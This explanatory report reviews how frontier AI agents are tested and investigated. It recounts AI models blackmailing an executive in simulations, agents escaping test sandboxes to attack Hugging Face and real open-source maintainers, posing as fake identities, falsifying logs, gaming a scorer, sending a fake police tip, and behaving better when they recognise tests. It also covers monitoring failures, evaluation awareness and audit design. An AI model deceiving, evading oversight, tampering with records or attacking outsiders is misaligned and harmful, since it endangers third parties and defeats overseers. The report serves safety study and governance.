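*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA, a hazard analysis method, to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might steal the company's code. The analysis covers the people and software around the agent as well as the model. In one unsafe case, staff shut the agent down too late after an attempted theft. In another, the scaffolding clears the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent can still read notes it saved in ordinary files. Only asking the model whether it would steal code would not reveal either problem.

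STPA takes fairly little staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is, and it can't find a danger that involves something missing from the diagram. Mylius also demonstrates STPA only on a hypothetical system, so the work does not measure how many more hazards it finds than a group of experts would.

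### A contest for attackers and a conflict of goals

Red-teaming means having people try to make a system fail. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a public red-teaming contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Contestants tried to make 22 agents break their instructions in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

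About one in 30 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had this chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less uniform, but in a later test using the contest's best attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, a kind of common-cause failure that worries reliability engineers.

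A contest like this is good at finding weaknesses because participants change their approach when an attack fails. It is weak evidence of how often an agent will fail in ordinary use, where most suppliers are not trying to defraud it.

An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the agent read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Its instructions included a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

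When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, blackmail almost disappeared, so those pressures caused it. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. The scenario was contrived, however, because it put the damaging secret in front of the agent and left it few other ways to pursue its goal. The study shows that these models could resort to blackmail under pressure, but the 96% figure does not predict how often they would do so in a real office. Developers have since replaced the models.

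### The AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

The clearest evidence that such behaviour can occur outside a simulation came from a test that went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, where the agents had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both were common practice in tests meant to measure a model's full ability.

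In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out such actions occurring in about 7% of runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions where it expected other people's AI systems to read them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

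One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The runs were therefore not independent, so nine in 43 can't be treated as the ordinary failure rate of a single agent.

AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier, and nothing had been set up to watch the agents as they worked. AISI identified several other contributing causes:

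- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible by legitimate means.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that the models' training made this unnecessary.
- AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also behaved this way in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, is adding live monitoring, and checks that its tasks can be solved as intended. AISI also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

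### Telling the agent that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation is that it honestly believed this and would have stopped if it had known the targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

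When a long task produces more text than a model can handle, the scaffolding replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. A simulator without internet access imitated the agent's tools from that point on. They tested each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

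Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, with only about four clarifications, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Mythos 5 would therefore have scored much better on an ethics questionnaire than its conduct justified.

An explicit order worked better than facts alone. When the summary also contained a section telling the agent not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 4% and 30%, which is far too high for an agent with internet access.

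Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its treatment of the evidence was influenced by which conclusion would let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons for saying no. For example, it treated signs that he used an AI coding assistant as proof that he was a bot, and sometimes cited the year being 2026. Every invalid reason they found favoured the view that he was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

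The evidence that training caused the behavior is weaker. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influenced its actions.

A second experiment put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, two to five times each, and measured how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

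| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
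| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column suggests different reasons for the two zeros. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds, but it may also have recognised that it was in a test.

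### Evaluation awareness

Test results can be wrong in either direction when a model detects signs that it is being tested. If the signs suggest that its surroundings are simulated, the model may do things that it would not do to real people, and the test will overstate the danger. A model may also behave better than usual when it detects signs that someone is checking its conduct, which leads the test to understate the danger. Evaluation awareness usually refers to this second case.

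In the experiment with 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned one much more often and attacked far less. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the lower attack rates, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

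The effect on a pass result can be large. Suppose that an agent recognises a fraction a of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then

observed failure rate = (1 − a) × failure rate when unaware.

If the agent recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does, an observed failure rate of 1% means it fails 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Similarly, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs would count as evidence of how it behaves when unaware, so its highest plausible failure rate would be 1%, not 0.1%. If it recognises every test, a perfect score is no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

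There is good evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. That comparison alone can't establish whether the belief or the behaviour came first. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, because the researchers varied the models' awareness of being tested and found that increasing it reduced covert misbehaviour. Special training in the same study cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% of cases, but some of that improvement may have come from the model recognising tests.

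Testers have tried several countermeasures, including more realistic tests. OpenAI's imitation of staff coding sessions fooled a judging model about half the time, but AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the main results of its July replay because it found the model too aware of the simulation.

Testers can also look for signs that a model knows it is being tested and discount the affected runs. How much awareness they find depends on their method. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test while it worked, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true level of awareness probably lies between the two rates.

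A third approach is to alter the model's internal signals so that it is less likely to treat a situation as a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This approach exposes behaviour that an ordinary test would miss, but it requires access to the model's internals. The change may also affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether the model treats the situation as a test.

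UK AISI found that neither Anthropic's Mythos Preview nor its Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research in simulations, but it still could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. Models can also mistake real work for a test. OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that the model thought it was in a simulation, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. An agent that mistook a real bank account for a simulated one could be dangerous, so testers should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said that nothing was real.

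### What tests have changed

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model would also go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. It had been expected to improve most at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so these faults affected its main selling point most.

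The decision is good evidence that a stress test can stop a commercial release, but weaker evidence that developers can be left to test their own systems, since OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged the result. A company with less money or stronger competitors might have decided differently.

Outside tests have also led to changes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's next flagship model before its release and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied versions with different layers of protection removed. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests related to evading biological screening, which previous models had usually refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a version that refused every such request.

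Versions with all the safeguards had always refused these requests, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the weakness. But the outer filters would have been the only working protection. SecureBio found the problem because it could test versions that the public never sees. Its work mainly tested the model's knowledge and refusals, so a business can't learn much from it about how the same model behaves during a long task with access to payments.

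Short tests can miss what happens in long tasks. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before staff could use its Mythos Preview model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. It concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but should matter less than gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. That seems right for long tasks, though monitoring protects outsiders only if it can stop an agent before an action takes effect.

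### Who should do the testing?

Developers have the best access to their models and can test them throughout development. OpenAI's public report on GPT-6.2's safety tests, called a system card, covers biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and internal deployment. Outside testers are unlikely to match that range soon. But a developer that finds a serious fault has to choose between its own revenue and other people's safety.

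Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine the whole company as well as individual models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors mainly assess particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
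| 2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even a good audit today can't rule out that a company is hiding something important. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, and might gain from a larger market for audits. That is no reason to reject the levels, which set out the limits of current practice quite frankly.

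The main concern with paid auditors is that companies can choose ones likely to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire auditors to check their pollution. For some of these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. AI is much harder to measure than pollution, but its auditors have the same incentive to please the companies that hire them.

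Brundage and colleagues recommend new ways of paying auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These safeguards are becoming more urgent because, as Reuters reported, six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, it will repeat the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

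Nonprofits such as SecureBio and METR have less reason to please developers if donors pay for their work, but they still need permission to see unreleased models and get little time to test them. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks and wide access to records and staff to review a set of past incidents.

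Government testers do not depend on fees and can handle secrets, and developers trusted AISI enough to let it switch off their filters. But public bodies can also make serious mistakes, as AISI did in its July test. Governments would also need many more specialists to check every frontier model without outside help. Even the FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers.

Developers should probably run the broadest tests and outsiders should repeat the most important ones, with a public body choosing the outsiders and setting the pass mark. An audit's conclusions should also lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues argue. This can happen quickly. For example, OpenAI gave SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 days after testing began.

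## Case reports: agent incidents of 2026 and how they were investigated

The largest agent incident of 2026, like the one at the AI Security Institute, began as a test of how well models can attack computer systems. It led to the first detailed outside inquiry into agents' conduct at a frontier developer. The inquiry shows what such investigations can find out and how much they depend on the terms the developer accepts.

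### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. As is common in such tests, OpenAI switched off the filters its products use to block cyberattacks and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel, each supposedly cut off from the internet and from the others.

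Some of the agents left the test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and falsified some records of their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

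The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data from Hugging Face and copied four of its private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

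| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving one another notes in a shared internal service, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but decide that they need not stop the run. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service. Responders find that agents had taken control of it, and they rebuild it. |
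| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI tells Hugging Face and stops the tests. |
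| 21 July | OpenAI makes the incident public. |

OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face directly. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff connected it to the attack only when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind.

OpenAI concedes that earlier signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Staff who handled the June alert had seen that agents were using the service as a message board. But when the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. As with TWA Flight 514 and Three Mile Island, a warning had not reached the people who needed it, even though this time it only had to pass between people at the same company.

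The test contributed to the incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of a task, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

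On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. High-risk tests no longer have any route to the live internet. OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to its training runs and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

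OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so catching the same incident again is an easy test. Staff did receive the June alert but let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitoring.

### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

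On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The agreement set seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, their collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed.

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. After they pointed out gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited them back and supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They revised their account substantially after each return visit. They also had the contents of the main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

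To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, though many transcripts had small gaps.

METR's most useful finding is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The Decoder had described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes the agents as searching for solutions. But METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had not earned. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already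 had. Hiding the test's answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The agents were also more organised than if each had been cheating alone. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Most of the agents' deception was aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A typical example of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

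Three researchers had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using a model that took part in the attack to investigate it is another possible common-cause failure, since the model may excuse in other agents what it does itself.

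METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The restrictions on scope were more serious. OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from the last week. Those dates excluded the first message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the safeguards had worked, and how well OpenAI had responded. Under similar terms, air accident investigators could describe what the pilots did in the final minutes, but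 could not examine their training or why the airline had ignored earlier warnings.

OpenAI's own report covers several of these subjects, but METR did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account was more technical. In September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. By then, researchers had identified at least ten more such sites, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

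Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* were harsher. One argued the method would fail catastrophically against a truly dangerous system. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data.

The investigators called their inquiry an "excellent precedent". They have a good case on access to evidence, because OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, within weeks of the event and while its own investigation was still under way. But METR also admitted worrying that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and said this worry influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that depends on developers for future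 invitations has a reason to be lenient, so the inquiry is a poor precedent for who should set the terms of an investigation.

### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. It had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. The same outside partner had built all four tests. In each, the model's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

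The fourth intrusion happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed it. Staff found the relevant transcripts in August while collecting records in preparation for an inquiry by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

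In October Anthropic reported milder cases, some on US government websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had little effect on the outside world. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

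Two of these cases became public in more detail. In one, Claude was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Claude filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said Claude had not compromised its systems.

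In the other case, a Claude model interacted with randomly selected websites during a test. One site collected information about unsolved killings in Philadelphia, and in July the model sent the police a made-up tip, posing as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months. False tips waste detectives' time and could direct suspicion at an innocent person, so a test of ordinary web browsing can also affect people outside it. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

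Most of the delay in these cases came before the developer knew about the incident. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face the day it found out. Anthropic took about two months to discover the false tip and about seven months to discover the January intrusion. Even a very short reporting deadline would have removed little of this delay if it started at discovery, but better monitoring could have removed much more.

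METR's planned eight-week review of Anthropic's incidents looks broader than its inquiry at OpenAI. Casar's office wrote its letter while the review was still pending, and asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or releases until METR had finished. It also asked again whether anyone had collected and reviewed network logs from the test environments before 23 July, a question Anthropic had not answered. A log of outgoing connections might have revealed the configuration mistake without anyone having to interpret a model's behaviour.

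### What an investigator needs

An investigator has to explain why an agent acted as it did, and the visible outcome is rarely enough to do that. Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of causes. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and contextual factors come from its task and surroundings. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent noticed, understood or acted on information, though they use the term without assuming that agents think as people do. Each kind of cause calls for different records, and the inquiry at OpenAI had only some of them.

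| Kind of cause | Useful records | What the investigators at OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training methods, model version, changes between versions, scaffolding, access to the model itself | Little, because training was out of scope and they could not run the main model |
| Context | Instructions, tools, and text from websites or other agents | The task instructions and the contents of the main message board |
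| Cognitive error | Written reasoning, actions and their times | About 1,300 transcripts, without exact times for individual actions |

Investigators also need to reconstruct an incident, which requires the same version of the model and its software. Unlike crash investigators, who can't rerun a pilot's decisions, AI investigators can rerun a model from just before it went wrong and change one detail at a time, as the AI Security Institute did after its own incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted its research model, which was a sensible way to contain it but prevented METR from running such an experiment. An inquiry could ask for supervised use of the model in a sealed environment instead.

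Investigators also need developers to keep records long enough. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. For some approved customers, developers had agreed to store nothing. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip in July and nobody had noticed until late September, a developer following a 30-day rule would already have deleted the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it if an investigation becomes necessary, and keeping logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases. Longer storage costs more and leaves more private information that could be stolen.

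An agent's log is the closest equivalent to an aircraft's flight recorder, but it needs protection from the agent rather than from a crash. More than 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. But OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board's contents in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

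According to Hoefer, three US federal agencies published guidance in October that asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. For an agent, tamper resistance mainly means that a separate system should write the log as events happen and store it where the agent cannot edit or delete it. The log should record what actually ran and what came back, because the agent's own account may be false. This is ordinary security practice and costs much less than a crash-proof flight recorder, but it has to be in place before the incident.

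Agent logs have an advantage over flight recorders because a transcript may contain pages of reasoning before each action, while a cockpit recording captures only what the crew say aloud. METR could work out why agents joined the attack largely because the agents had written down their reasons. But written reasoning can mislead, so investigators should check it against the agents' actions and, where possible, against a rerun.

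### Proposals for a public investigation board

METR has called for independent root-cause investigations after serious agent incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of its investigators at OpenAI, was due to address senators at a private briefing on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Some readers of the METR report wanted to go further and guarantee by law the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash.

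A public board for AI would need subpoena power to compel people to hand over records or testify. It would choose its own questions and dates, order developers to preserve evidence, and publish its conclusions without their permission. At OpenAI, it could have started with the first notes in May and asked why staff let the June run continue. It could also have examined whether training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the proposed remedies were adequate. Like the transportation board, it would not need the power to punish anyone or order changes.

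Public authorities are already investigating OpenAI. House Democrats sent it 23 questions, 15 states told it to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry, according to The Next Web. These officials have legal powers that METR lacks, but attorneys general look for legal violations and members of Congress have political aims. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what engineers knew and when, which makes it as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone who wants to prevent the next incident. A company that expects lawsuits will have its lawyers edit the report. A board could reduce this problem if courts could not use its conclusions as evidence, as with American air accident reports.

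Developers' concerns about confidentiality are reasonable. Transcripts can reveal unpatched security flaws and training methods that are valuable to competitors. OpenAI removed details from the METR report to protect its intellectual property, including some about how it had trained and used the research model. Customers' logs may also contain personal or medical information. These concerns justify restricting publication, as with cockpit recordings, but not withholding evidence from investigators.

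Expertise would be harder to find. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical skill to analyse agent incidents in depth, and the few people who have it can earn far more at the companies they would investigate. A board could borrow staff from the developer, as air accident investigators do from manufacturers, but those staff would have the same conflict of interest. Borrowing most of them from other developers and nonprofits would be safer, though using competitors' staff would raise the secrecy problem again.

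The cost looks manageable. If a board spent as much on computing for each incident as METR used at OpenAI, investigating 50 incidents a year would cost $20 million, before salaries. Most incidents involve far fewer agents and would cost much less. A board would have more difficulty staying independent, because it would probably need frontier models to read the transcripts and would have to get those models from the companies it investigates. It could at least use a model from a developer other than the one whose model caused the incident.

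A board would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales that could help. *Overreach* measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and *deceptiveness* measures what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence. The 20 visa applications would probably score low on deceptiveness, while an agent that rewrites its own log would score high even if it caused no damage. Harm to outsiders would need a separate scale, since the false tip mattered to the police whether or not the model had tried to hide it.

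### How often do such incidents happen?

METR has documented dozens of agent incidents across the major AI companies, The Decoder reported, enough to show that the problem is not confined to one developer or one badly designed test. A failure rate can't be calculated from this total because nobody has counted the runs without incidents, and the total includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed.

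The figures from the Hugging Face incident are easy to misuse for the same reason. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, but METR got its transcripts by searching the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched for those that had used the board. The agents also influenced one another, so their 700 decisions to join are much weaker evidence than 700 independent failures would be. In some respects, the whole attack counts as a single event.

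Anthropic's large scan has a clearer total, but four intrusions in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful rate either, because most of those agents had no internet access and so could not have broken into outside systems. A meaningful rate would divide by the number of agents that had both internet access and a reason to attack something, which may be a tiny fraction of the total.

The scan may also have missed some incidents. It found all four known incidents again, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Four successes are therefore too few to rule out that it missed as many incidents as it found. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain undiscovered.

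Comparisons between companies are just as unreliable. Anthropic has published more separate incidents than many developers, which could mean that its models misbehave more often, that it searches harder for incidents, or that it is more willing to report them. As with bird strikes, more reports don't necessarily mean more danger, and ranking developers by reported incidents could make the most open one look the most dangerous.

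Even an accurate rate from these tests would not apply directly to customers' agents. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions from its products could reduce attempts to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. But customers run far more agents than OpenAI's testers do, and give them work that no test has covered.

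## Incident-reporting laws applied to real incidents

The public learned of the 2026 incidents mainly because developers, victims or outside researchers chose to disclose them. California and the European Union already required developers to report some incidents to a public authority. But California officials said the state's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU law does.

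### Who must report, and what

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. To show that they comply, developers can sign a code of practice that fills in details such as deadlines.

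| | California: SB 53 | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
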